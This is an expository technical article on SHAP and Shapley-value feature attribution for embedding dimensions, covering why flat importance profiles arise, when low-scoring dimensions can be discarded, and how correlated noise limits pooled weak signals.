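# Feature attribution on distributed representations: why low importance for every dimension does not mean no information

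## What an importance score on one embedding dimension measures

Researchers use feature attribution to find out what a model's predictions depend on. They divide the model's output, or its performance, among its inputs as numerical scores. The best-known method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses a rule from cooperative game theory to assign each input a share of the prediction. It suits inputs that are meaningful individually, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. But many models now take an embedding as input, which is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that an earlier model uses to represent a word, a text, an image or a voice. Each position in the list is a dimension. When researchers score these dimensions one at a time, they can find that every score is small even though the model predicts well.

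Long contact with Persian left Hindi with many pairs of synonyms in which one word comes from Sanskrit and the other from Persian or Arabic. *Rāṣṭra* and *qaum* both mean "nation"; *senā* and *fauj* both mean "army". A study of 135 such pairs tested whether a classifier can tell the two origins apart from usage alone. Each word was represented by a vector of 200 numbers, which an embedding model had learned from the contexts in which the word occurs. The classifier was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Across 100,000 random splits of the words into training and test sets, it identified the origin of unseen words correctly about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Since every word has a synonym in the other class, the forest is unlikely to have relied on a difference in topic between the classes.

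Yet none of the 200 dimensions looks important. Even the strongest has SHAP values that range only from −0.10 to +0.06 across the words. Dropping the 50 words that the forest most often got wrong made the task easier and raised its accuracy to 95%, but still no single dimension had a large effect.

The same study retrained the forest on only part of each vector, 100 times for every length from 1 to 200. The forest did badly with very few dimensions but passed 80% with the first 50, and the other 150 added only a few more points. Picking the dimensions at random gave a more ragged curve, but it levelled off at a similar number. So the forest needs a fair number of dimensions, and it does not seem to matter much which ones.

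Rautenberg, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2023) found something similar in speech. In *On Feature Importance and Interpretability of Speaker Representations*, they predicted the average pitch of a voice from a 64-dimensional speaker embedding, which a network had learned from recordings without pitch labels. Their best models accounted for 97% of the variance in pitch among speakers held out of training. They then computed SHAP values on 3,000 utterances to find which components hold the pitch, and found the information "pretty much spread out" over the vector. They rescaled the scores to sum to 1, so their chart shows how evenly the scores are distributed but not their absolute size. A flat profile, in the full sense, is a set of importance scores in which no dimension stands out and each score is small.

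### Why the dimensions have no names

The dimensions of a word embedding have no meanings assigned in advance, unlike the columns of a hospital dataset, where someone decided that the fourth column holds blood pressure. A typical word-embedding model starts with random numbers for every word and adjusts them all together until words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. The training objective rewards the right relations between whole vectors and doesn't reserve dimension 37 for formality or religion. A second training run from a different random start will usually put quite different numbers in that dimension.

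This makes a score on one dimension harder to interpret than a score on blood pressure. A doctor already knows what blood pressure measures, but a linguist who learns that dimension 37 drove a prediction still has to find out what that dimension tracks, if it tracks anything in particular. The score is still well defined. The forest takes in 200 separate numbers and each tree splits on one of them at a time, so it is legitimate to measure the contribution of one number.

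### The Shapley value

The rule behind SHAP comes from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley about how players who cooperate should share what they earn. A game has a set $N$ of $d$ players and a value function $v$, which gives the payoff $v(S)$ that each coalition $S$ would earn by itself; the empty coalition earns nothing. What player $i$ adds to a coalition, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, is the player's marginal contribution. It depends on who is already there. Shapley's solution is to let the players arrive one at a time, in every possible order, and to average what player $i$ adds on arrival:

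$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ when all orders are equally likely. Suppose two players earn 1 together and nothing alone. Whoever arrives second adds 1, and each player arrives second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

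Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods, list the four properties that together single out this rule:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to $v(N)$, the payoff of all players together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
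- Additivity: the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each (and if all payoffs double, so do the shares).

No other rule has all four properties. The proof starts with a game that has value 1 when every player in some group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ add nothing, so they get zero. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets $1/|T|$. Every game is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity fixes the shares in every game.

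The converse of the null-player property is false. A player with a share of zero may still matter, because its positive contributions to some coalitions can cancel its negative contributions to others.

### From players to dimensions

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP by treating the features of a single input as the players. The payoff of a coalition is the model's expected output when only the features in that coalition are known, measured from the model's average output. By efficiency, the SHAP values for an input $x$ then sum to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction:

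$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

According to the SHAP documentation, SHAP values for a scikit-learn random forest classifier are in units of probability. If the Hindi forest is of that kind, its average prediction is close to 0.5, because the two classes are equally large. For a word that the forest classifies with near certainty, the 200 SHAP values then sum to roughly +0.5 or −0.5, so an equal share would be 0.0025 in size. The most extreme value, −0.10, is forty times that size and a fifth of the distance from the average to certainty. The strongest dimension therefore cannot come close to determining a word's class alone, but for at least one word it contributes far more than an equal share.

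Calculating the shares exactly means running the formula over every subset of the features, which Sarpong and Commey consider practical for up to about 20 features. Decision trees are an exception, because the TreeSHAP algorithm uses their structure to calculate exact shares quickly. For other models, analysts mostly use KernelSHAP, which estimates the shares from a sample of the subsets. Rautenberg and colleagues used it for their speech models.

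A more serious difficulty is what "only some features are known" could mean. A forest that expects 200 numbers cannot run on 57 of them. Something has to fill the gaps, and two value functions do it in different ways. In both, $x_S$ stands for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the unknown ones, and for simplicity the constant average output is left out:

$$v^{\text{int}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\qquad v^{\text{obs}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

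The interventional value function draws the absent features from their marginal distribution, regardless of the known values. The observational value function draws them conditionally on the known values, so the filled-in values are consistent with them. Sarpong and Commey note that the two functions agree only when the features are independent.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which the interventional and observational value functions produce very different scores. Two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with even odds, and the model outputs the first and ignores the second. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the SHAP values must sum to 1/2. Under the interventional value function, the first feature gets 1/2 and the second gets 0. Under the observational one, knowing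 the second feature reveals the first. Adding the second feature before the first therefore raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, while adding it after the first changes nothing. Its SHAP value is the average of these two changes, 1/4, which is the same as that of the feature the model uses.

Now suppose there are 200 identical features and the model still uses only the first. The observational SHAP values form a flat profile, each equal to 1/200 of the total, while the interventional values assign the whole total to the first feature and zero to the others. Real embedding dimensions are not copies of each other, but they are often correlated, so interpreting a flat profile requires knowing which value function produced it.

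Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right one. On their view, an attribution concerns the model itself, in which the inputs cause the output, so it should measure how the output changes when somebody sets an input to a given value. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the observational version and treated the interventional one as a convenient approximation to it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) favors neither version in general and argues that the choice depends on whether the analyst wants to describe the model or the relations in the data behind it. This second position seems more useful for embeddings, because finding which numbers the forest uses is a different task from finding where the vector holds information about a word's origin.

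*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that both versions have drawbacks. The observational version needs a model of how the features depend on each other, which for 200 dimensions and 270 words would be largely guesswork. The interventional version runs the model on inputs unlike any in the data. For word vectors, that means replacing some numbers in the vector of "water" with those from *senā* and having the forest predict the origin of a word that does not exist. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) reports that the interventional version is more widely used because conditional distributions are so hard to sample from.

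An analyst may not notice which calculation the software uses. For tree models, recent versions of the SHAP package default to the interventional calculation if the user supplies a background dataset. Otherwise, the package follows the trees and weights each branch by the number of training examples that went down it. The two settings can give different scores for the same forest and the same words.

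### The linear case

For a linear model the whole calculation collapses into one line. Let $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$. Under the interventional value function, each known dimension enters with its actual value $x_j$ and each unknown one with its mean $E[X_j]$. Learning dimension $i$ swaps $w_i E[X_i]$ for $w_i x_i$. The swap has the same size whatever else the coalition holds, so averaging over orders changes nothing:

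$$\phi_i = w_i\,\bigl(x_i - E[X_i]\bigr)$$

The SHAP value is the weight times the feature's deviation from its mean. Lundberg and Lee state this result under the assumption that the features are independent, but the interventional version does not need the assumption. (They also give the baseline as $b$, which is right only when the weighted means sum to zero. In general it is the average prediction.)

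A dimension can score low in this formula because the model gives it little weight or because its value barely varies from item to item. Even a dimension with a large weight scores zero for any word whose value on that dimension equals the mean. The formula is also relevant in practice, since plain linear regression accounted for 95% of the variance in pitch in the speech study, two percentage points less than the best models.

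### Scores for a whole dataset

SHAP values belong to one input at a time. The bars in a typical importance chart are aggregate SHAP values, the mean of the absolute SHAP values over a dataset:

$$\overline{\phi_i} = E\,\bigl|\phi_i(X)\bigr|$$

The absolute value is necessary because the signed values tend to cancel. In the linear case, they average exactly zero over the data for every dimension, however large its weight. The aggregate measures how far a dimension typically moves the prediction away from the average, in either direction. For a linear model, that is $|w_i|$ times the mean absolute deviation of the feature. Efficiency holds only as an inequality. The aggregate values sum to at least the average distance between a prediction and the mean prediction, and to more than that whenever dimensions push the prediction in opposite directions on the same item.

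SHAP values are calculated without the true labels. They explain a model's output, and they sum to that output whether the model is good or bad. To account for accuracy, the analyst has to change the payoff. A method called SAGE does this by applying the Shapley rule to the model's performance over the whole dataset.

The simpler leave-one-out score is the change in output or performance from removing one dimension and keeping all the others, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. One way to compute it is to keep the trained model and replace the dimension's value with an average or random one, which measures how much that model relies on the dimension. Another is to train a new model without the dimension, which measures whether the dimension contributes anything that the others cannot replace.

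In the Shapley formula, the leave-one-out case is the single term in which player $i$ arrives last. Its weight is $1/d$, or 0.5% for a 200-dimensional embedding. The other 99.5% of the weight goes to coalitions in which at least one other dimension is also missing, so the two scores can differ widely. For example, the two players from earlier who earn 1 together and nothing apart each have a leave-one-out score of 1, because removing either one loses everything, but a Shapley value of 1/2. If instead either player can earn 1 alone and they earn no more together, each has a leave-one-out score of 0, because the other still earns 1, and the Shapley value is again 1/2.

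Permutation importance shuffles the values of one dimension among the items in the dataset and records how much the trained model's performance drops. Shuffling preserves the dimension's overall distribution but assigns its values to the wrong words. The score measures how much of the model's accuracy depends on that dimension matching its item, with the other 199 dimensions intact. The method takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining. Like interventional SHAP, it gives the model vectors that combine values from different items, and like leave-one-out, it can give a low score to a dimension whose information is also available in other dimensions.

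All of these scores apply to single dimensions, but embeddings may not be organised that way. In a distributed representation, each feature involves many dimensions and each dimension contributes to many features. Researchers widely regard learned embeddings as distributed, and some think networks also represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

The Hindi forest gets seven words in eight right, yet each of its 200 importance scores is low. Most of the dimensions may really be dispensable, or each may hold a small share of a signal that is large in total. Perhaps the analyst should have scored blocks of dimensions, or different axes altogether. Importance scores also might not measure information at all. What to do next, including whether to delete any dimensions, depends on which of these explanations is correct.

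## The view that low-scoring dimensions can be discarded

The simplest interpretation of a low score is that the model hardly uses the dimension. An analyst who accepts this can rank the dimensions by aggregate SHAP value, keep the highest-ranked ones and delete the rest. This practice is also common outside work on embeddings. *Rational Design of Single-Phase High-Entropy Oxides via Large Language Model Data Mining*, a materials-science paper that selects features with SHAP, states that a feature whose SHAP value is close to 0 contributes little or nothing to the model's decisions.

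That premise is the converse of the null-player property, so it can fail when a dimension's contributions to different coalitions cancel. Such cancellation seems implausible for an aggregate score, though, because an average of absolute values is zero only if the contributions cancel within every item in the dataset.

A firmer argument comes from linear models, where a dimension's SHAP value is exactly how far the prediction moves when the dimension's value is replaced with its mean. The aggregate score is the average size of that change, so a low score means, by definition, that replacing the dimension with its mean changes predictions little on average.

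Some results also support this practice. In *SHAP-CAT*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) grade breast cancer from microscope images of tissue, representing each image as a 512-dimensional vector. They wanted to combine three kinds of image by multiplying their dimensions together, but using all 512 would have produced about 134 million products. So they trained a random forest on the vectors, calculated SHAP values and kept the 32 dimensions with the highest scores. Nine classifiers reached accuracies of 82% to 90% on those dimensions. Each was 5 to 13 percentage points more accurate on them than on the best of three random draws of 32 dimensions.

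*MEGH-DDI*, a system that predicts interactions between drugs, applies the same idea to molecules, which the encoder MolT5 turns into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Its rationale is that principal component analysis, the usual way to compress vectors, considers only how the data are distributed, while a SHAP ranking also takes the prediction task into account. *On-device Content-based Recommendation with Single-shot Embedding Pruning* (2024), which prunes the embeddings of a recommender system, lists the null-player, symmetry and efficiency properties as reasons to prune by Shapley value. In an earlier experiment, *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) ranked values inside networks trained on handwritten digits instead of input features. The researchers removed the values with the smallest Shapley values first and found that they could remove most of them without hurting performance. The network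 trained to have sparse scores held up best, whereas in a flat profile every dimension has a similarly low score.

### A zero score for a feature the model needs

Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether a small aggregate SHAP value justifies discarding a feature. In their test, a feature can be discarded only if any two items that agree on all the other features get the same output.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a counterexample with two features in which all the data lie on a ring in the plane. The output varies with both features, yet the first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, so its aggregate score is also zero. This is possible because interventional SHAP fills in unknown features with values from other items. Combining the horizontal position of one ring point with the vertical position of another often gives a point off the ring, where there is no data.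 The function can take any values there without changing its output on real data, and they used a linear program to find values that make the first feature's contributions cancel everywhere on the ring.

A smaller example has three equally common data items, with $(x_1, x_2)$ equal to $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The model outputs $x_1$ when $x_2 = 0$ and $-5x_1$ when $x_2 = 1$. On all three items the output equals $x_1$, and the average output is 0.

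Now take the first feature of the item $(1, 0)$. If it arrives before the second, SHAP fills in $x_2$ from the dataset, where it is 0 two-thirds of the time and 1 the rest of the time:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-5) = -1$$

Adding $x_1 = 1$ before $x_2$ lowers the expected output from 0 to −1. If $x_2 = 0$ is added first, the expected output is 0, and adding $x_1 = 1$ then raises it to 1. The two contributions average to zero. For $(-1, 0)$ the signs are reversed and the average is again zero, and for $(0, 1)$ every term is zero.

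The first feature therefore has an aggregate score of exactly zero, although it equals the output on the data. All the attribution goes to the second feature, which an analyst could delete without loss because $x_1$ alone determines the output. Ranking by aggregate SHAP value would remove the wrong feature. This happens because of the −5 at $(1, 1)$, a combination that never occurs.

The counterexample only establishes that exact cancellation can happen, and a trained model is unlikely to arrive at it by accident. But the gap it relies on is wide for embeddings, where nearly every mixed vector belongs to no real word. People can also exploit the gap on purpose, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work from 2020 that used it to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

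### Scoring shuffled data

The remedy is to calculate SHAP values on the mixed items too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as the set of all points whose individual feature values are possible, whether or not the combination occurs in the data. For the ring, the extended support is the surrounding square. Their first theorem is that the function does not depend on feature $i$ anywhere on the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on it. The extended support includes the real data, so a feature that meets this condition is also safe to delete for real items.

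The proof writes the SHAP value as the difference between two averages, $A_i f - B_i f$, where $A_i f$ averages the payoffs of coalitions that include feature $i$ and $B_i f$ averages the payoffs of coalitions that exclude it. $B_i f$ never depends on feature $i$. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, the two averages are equal, so $A_i f$ doesn't depend on feature $i$ either. The hard part is to show that $A_i$ loses no information about the function. It follows that $A_i$ cannot turn a function that depends on feature $i$ into one that doesn't, so $f$ itself must not depend on the feature.

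Scores in practice are small rather than zero, and the second theorem deals with these. Let $\mu^*$ be the distribution in which every feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. Suppose that $f$ takes values between 0 and 1, and that the aggregate SHAP value of feature $i$, calculated entirely under $\mu^*$, is at most $\epsilon$. Then some function $g$ that ignores feature $i$ satisfies

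$$E_{X \sim \mu^*}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr] < d^2\,\epsilon$$

Analysts can approximate $\mu^*$ by shuffling each column of the data table independently and then running SHAP on the shuffled table. This takes a few lines of code and no change to the SHAP package. In the hand-worked case, shuffling creates items such as $(1, 1)$, where the first feature has a SHAP value of −3, and the first feature's expected aggregate score rises from 0 to 2/3. The second feature also scores high on shuffled items, because the model uses it there. An analyst who follows the remedy would keep both features, although one is enough for the real items.

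A third theorem covers KernelSHAP, which fits a linear regression to the model's outputs on sampled coalitions and uses the coefficients to estimate the SHAP values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues know of no bound on the error of those estimates, so they prove a result about the KernelSHAP scores directly. The bound becomes $d^2(\epsilon + \eta)$, where $\eta$ is the gap between the scores from a finite sample and their limit as the sample grows.

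### What the small-score theorem guarantees for an embedding

For a function with values between 0 and 1, even the constant 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25. A bound above 0.25 is therefore worthless, because a "model" that ignores every feature already does as well. Many text embeddings have 768 dimensions, and $768^2$ is 589,824. The bound is informative only if

$$\epsilon < \frac{0.25}{768^2} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{-7}$$

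or about 4.2 in ten million. With KernelSHAP, the sampling error $\eta$ has to fit under the same limit, which is a great deal to ask of an estimate from sampled coalitions.

Cut-offs used in practice are far from this. *A deep learning model for automated assessment of neonates at risk*, a study of newborns' movements on video, discarded clinical variables with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.025 or less and kept 95 features in all. Even if that network's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the analysts had shuffled their data, the bound for a variable at the cut-off would be over 225. For the 200-dimensional Hindi word vectors in *The power of context* (2026), the limit is 0.00000625. An equal share of a near-certain prediction was 0.0025, which is 400 times that limit.

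The theorem can hardly ever justify deleting dimensions when the scores are spread evenly. If predictions on the shuffled data differ from their mean by 0.3 on average, the aggregate scores sum to at least 0.3. Divided equally among 768 dimensions, that is about 0.0004 each, more than 900 times the limit. Every dimension can meet the limit only if the model's output is almost constant.

The factor $d^2$ is a worst case, however. When the features are independent, any model splits into uncorrelated pieces, each depending on one group of features. SHAP divides each piece equally among the features in its group, as in the simple games from the proof of Shapley's theorem, but deleting any one of those features removes the whole piece. If a piece depends on all 768 dimensions at once, each dimension gets a 768th of the credit, and the loss from deleting one is 768 times its score. Squaring the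 loss gives a factor of $768^2$.

Few models contain interactions like that. A decision tree with six levels, the default limit in the popular XGBoost software, tests at most six dimensions for any prediction, so none of its pieces involves more than six. The same holds for a sum of such trees. For these models $6^2 = 36$ can replace $d^2$, and the bound is informative for any score below about 0.007. With a score of 0.0004, the squared error is at most about 0.014. The case for deleting a single low-scoring dimension is therefore stronger than the general theorem implies, at least for shallow trees and for linear models, which have a factor of 1.

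Even with a smaller factor, the theorem would still measure error on shuffled data, and real embeddings may make up a tiny fraction of that data. For example, if 20 dimensions are always either all 0 or all 1, with equal probability, only two of the $2^{20}$ possible shuffled vectors, or about two in a million, match real ones. A replacement function could be wrong about every real item and still have a shuffled error of about two in a million. Scores of exactly zero avoid this problem because the first theorem holds at every point, but trained models on hundreds of dimensions rarely produce them.

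### From each dimension to all of them

The discussion so far has been about deleting one dimension while keeping the others. Compressing an embedding usually means removing many dimensions at once. Wang and colleagues deleted 480 of 512, and to justify that they needed the much stronger claim that all the low-scoring dimensions can be deleted together.

If the scores are exactly zero on the extended support, dimensions that can be discarded individually can also be discarded together. Changing one ignored dimension doesn't change the output and leads to another point of the extended support, where changing the next ignored dimension also has no effect, and so on through the list. This argument fails on real data. If two dimensions are copies of each other, an analyst can delete either one if the other is kept, but deleting both loses the information they share.

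Errors can also add up when the scores are small. Under the shuffled distribution, the squared error from deleting a set of dimensions can be as large as the sum of the errors from deleting each one. In the flat profile above, with six-level trees, each deletion may cause a squared error of up to 0.014. The bound is close to 0.25 after 17 deletions and is no longer informative from the eighteenth on.

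On real data the sum can grow faster, because correlated contributions move the output in the same direction. Suppose a linear model starts at 0.5 and adds the contributions of 100 dimensions, each of which equals +1 or −1 and moves the output up or down by 0.005. If all 100 have the same sign on every real item, the output is always 0 or 1. Each dimension has an aggregate score of only 0.005, and freezing one at its mean changes a prediction by that amount. Freezing all 100 turns every prediction into 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. On shuffled data, where the signs mostly offset each other, freezing all 100 gives a mean squared error of 0.0025.

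An importance chart can hide how much the low-scoring features contribute together, because it shows each feature's importance separately. In *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease*, which used hospital records with 1,092 features, the top 100 features accounted for 76.0% of the total importance. The other 992 averaged only about 0.02% each, which looks negligible, but together they accounted for 24%.

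The symmetry property, one of the standard reasons for pruning by Shapley value, makes it riskier to discard every dimension below a cut-off. Dimensions that do the same job get the same score, so they tend to be discarded together, even though the model needs one of them.

### Retraining and checking

In the example of the 100 matching dimensions, freezing them all ruins the model's predictions. But if the analyst deletes 99 of them and trains a new model, it can give the remaining dimension 100 times the weight and predict perfectly. The objections above apply to removing dimensions from the old model, and are much weaker when the analyst retrains on the reduced vectors and tests the result on items that weren't used to select the dimensions.

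*TuneAhead* (2026), which predicts how well a language model will perform after fine-tuning, uses a careful version of this procedure. It removes the weakest feature, retrains the predictor and accepts the removal only if the cross-validated error stays within a fixed tolerance. It stopped at 24 features, when no further removal passed this test. Because each removal is tested with only the remaining features, the procedure can detect when it is about to lose both of two duplicates. Once one is gone, removing the other raises the error. The SHAP ranking only determines which feature to try removing next, so a misleading score wastes some computing time but does no other harm.

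The same principle applies when features are added from the top of the ranking down. *Classifying Dominant Temporal Orientation without Pretrained Text Embeddings* (2026) retrained a text classifier on ever longer lists of its top-ranked grammatical features and found that accuracy rose until about the fortieth feature and then levelled off. *Neural Processing of Noise‐Vocoded Speech Under Divided Attention* added brain regions one at a time in SHAP order and checked accuracy on validation data at each step. In this approach, the scores only set the order in which features are added, and the evidence for dropping the rest is that adding them no longer improves accuracy.

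The check should use data that played no part in ranking the features. *MEGH-DDI* ranked its features on training data alone, as did *Physiologically Grounded Driver Behavior Classification* (2026), which cut 503 features to 250. The selection algorithm in *SHAP-CAT* calculates its SHAP values on a test split, and the study of newborns used all its samples, so in both cases test data influenced the selection. This leak is smaller than it sounds, because SHAP values don't depend on the true labels of the items they explain, but it makes the reported accuracies somewhat less trustworthy.

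For embeddings, the reduced model should also be compared with a model trained on the same number of dimensions picked at random. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that text embeddings behave much the same whether one keeps the first dimensions or a random selection, and the Hindi forest did well on a random 50 of its 200. If any 50 dimensions are enough for good accuracy, then good accuracy on the top 50 is not evidence for the ranking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for eliminating features, because better methods exist. They looked at ten scientific papers that use aggregate SHAP values and found that most focus on the top features, and that researchers are cautious about deleting the others.

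Wang and colleagues compared their top-ranked dimensions with random ones, and the top-ranked ones did clearly better. The random sets are also the best evidence of how much information the discarded dimensions hold. A random 32 of the 512 dimensions includes, on average, only two of the 32 top-ranked ones, and the rest come from the 480 that the ranking marks for deletion. With these random sets, their CatBoost classifier, a tree method like XGBoost, still graded about 84% of the images correctly, compared with 90% for the selected dimensions.

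## The view that the signal is divided among many dimensions

The low-ranked dimensions in the breast cancer study evidently held information about the grade, so their low scores need another explanation. The simplest explanation is that each dimension held a little of that information. *The power of context* interprets its Hindi result this way, concluding that predictive power is "distributed fairly evenly across the embedding space". On this view, a strong signal produces a flat profile when it is divided among several hundred dimensions.

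Arithmetic on hypothetical models can show whether this is possible, because the models' assumptions set the strength of the joint signal. The figures for the 768-dimensional models below come from the stated assumptions, not from experiments.

### A strong embedding ranked below a weak variable

Suppose a hospital predicts a risk score from each patient's age and a 768-dimensional embedding of the doctor's notes. The model is linear and its 769 inputs are independent. Each input has a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so "age" means age on a rescaled axis. Every dimension has a weight of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036, and age has a weight of 0.3:

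$$f(x, a) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{768}}\sum_{j=1}^{768} x_j + 0.3\,a$$

The means are all zero, so by the linear formula each input's SHAP value is its weight times its value. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.798. The aggregate SHAP values are therefore

$$\overline{\phi_j} = \frac{0.798}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.029 \qquad\qquad \overline{\phi_{\text{age}}} = 0.3 \times 0.798 \approx 0.239$$

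Age's bar in the importance chart is eight times as long as any other. But the variances of independent contributions add up. Each of the 768 embedding dimensions contributes 1/768 to the variance of the output, for a total of 1.0, while age contributes $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The embedding therefore accounts for 92% of the variation in the predictions and age for 8%.

The chart correctly shows that age moves the prediction more than any one dimension does. But comparing age's bar with a single dimension's bar does not support a conclusion about the whole embedding. Treated as one player, the embedding would have an aggregate score of 0.798, more than three times that of age.

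The length of each bar depends on how many dimensions share the signal. If $d$ independent dimensions of this kind contribute a total variance $V$ in equal parts, each has an aggregate SHAP value of $\sqrt{2V/(\pi d)}$. An embedding with four times as many dimensions and the same total variance would have bars half as long. In the hospital model, any variable with a weight above 0.036 would have the longest bar, even if it accounted for only slightly more than 0.1% of the variance.

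The gap is even wider for SAGE, the performance-based score that Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. If the hospital model is the best possible predictor of the true risk, and squared error measures its performance, each input's SAGE value equals the variance it contributes. Age then scores 0.09 and each dimension 0.0013, a ratio of 69 to 1, although the whole embedding contributes eleven times as much as age.

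### Pooling weak evidence

When a strong signal is divided among many dimensions, each one carries only a small part of it. Many dimensions that are nearly useless alone can therefore separate two classes well together.

Suppose two classes of items differ on each of 768 independent dimensions. Within each class, each dimension is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0.1 higher in one class than in the other. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a standard measure of how well a score separates two classes. It equals the probability that a random item from the class with the higher mean scores higher than a random item from the other class. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

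For a single dimension, take one item from each class and subtract the lower-class value from the higher-class value. The difference has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of $1 + 1 = 2$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that the difference is positive is

$$\text{AUC}_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.53$$

Now add up all 768 dimensions. The class means of the sum are $768 \times 0.1 = 76.8$ apart. The variance of the sum within a class is 768, so its standard deviation is only 27.7. The classes are now 2.77 standard deviations apart instead of 0.1, and

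$$\text{AUC}_{768} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.77}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.975$$

The gap between the classes grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. A cut-off halfway between the class means classifies 52% of items correctly with one dimension and 92% with all of them.

The best classifier for this problem has a flat SHAP profile. Its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities) are a linear function of the dimensions, with a weight of 0.1 on each. A single dimension typically moves the log-odds by 0.08. The average item is 3.84 away from even odds, which is 48 times the typical effect of one dimension.

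These figures assume that the classifier knows the shifts, but a real one has to estimate them from data. With 135 items in each class, the number of words of each origin in the Hindi study, the standard error of the difference between two class means is $\sqrt{2/135} \approx 0.12$, which is larger than the shift. A significance test at the usual 5% level would flag only about one dimension in eight, compared with one in twenty if there were no signal. Although the test would miss most dimensions, a classifier that used all 768 noisy estimates as its weights would reach an AUC of about 0.89 on new items. The estimation errors are independent across dimensions, so they largely average out in the sum.

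### The limit set by shared noise

This view depends heavily on the independence assumption. Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they asked how the brain combines the signals of many unreliable neurons.

Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, started from a puzzle. A single neuron can often detect a subtle change in a stimulus about as well as a trained observer can. If the brain pools many such neurons, their noise should average out and the observer should do much better than any one of them. They recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously while presenting the same stimuli repeatedly. The spike counts of the two neurons varied together only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.12, but their theoretical analysis found that even a weak correlation can substantially limit what the pool can signal.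 (The idea is older than their measurements. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex* credits it to early work on the nerves that carry bodily sensations.)

The calculation takes a few lines. Let $N$ dimensions each have variance 1 within a class and a shift $\delta$ between the classes, all in the same direction, and let every pair have a correlation $c$ within a class. The gap between the class means of the sum is still $N\delta$. Its variance now has $N$ terms of size 1, one for each dimension, and $N(N-1)$ terms of size $c$, one for each ordered pair:

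$$\text{Var} = N + N(N-1)\,c = N\,[1 + (N-1)\,c]$$

The sensitivity index $d'$ is the gap divided by the standard deviation. Squaring it gives

$$d'^2 = \frac{(N\delta)^2}{N\,[1+(N-1)\,c]} = \frac{N\delta^2}{1+(N-1)\,c} \qquad\qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

When $c = 0$, the dimensions are independent and $d'^2$ grows without limit as more are added, but for any positive $c$, $d'^2$ levels off at $\delta^2/c$. Summing the dimensions with equal weights is the best a classifier can do here, so no other choice of weights would raise this ceiling.

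For the two classes above, a correlation of 0.01 between dimensions raises the denominator from 1 to 8.67, which lowers $d'$ from 2.77 to 0.94 and the AUC from 0.975 to about 0.75. Even a million such dimensions could not raise the AUC above 0.76. The 768 dimensions now separate the classes only as well as 89 independent ones would, and no number of them could do better than $1/c = 100$ independent ones. Yet each dimension alone still has an AUC of 0.53, so single-dimension scores are the same whether the embedding separates the classes almost perfectly or only moderately. The correlation is also hard to detect, since distinguishing it from zero for one pair of dimensions would take roughly 40,000 items.

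Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, derive the same formula for neurons that either fire or stay silent. They assume a correlation of 0.1, which is typical of cortical and retinal neurons. In their example, a hundred independent neurons would have a signal-to-noise ratio ($d'^2$) of 100, but a hundred correlated neurons have a ratio of 9, and a thousand have a ratio of only 10.

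In an embedding, the counterpart of neural noise is variation among items of the same class. Two Hindi words of Persian origin may differ in topic or frequency, and such a difference could change many dimensions at once. In *NeurEO*, Van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026) used methods from neuroscience to study correlations between dimensions in AlphaEarth embeddings, which describe each small patch of the Earth's surface with 64 numbers. The numbers formed clusters whose members rose and fell together, and the embeddings' effective dimensionality was below 10 on a varied set of British landscapes. It increased as more locations were added, so the figure depends on the data as well as on the embedding.

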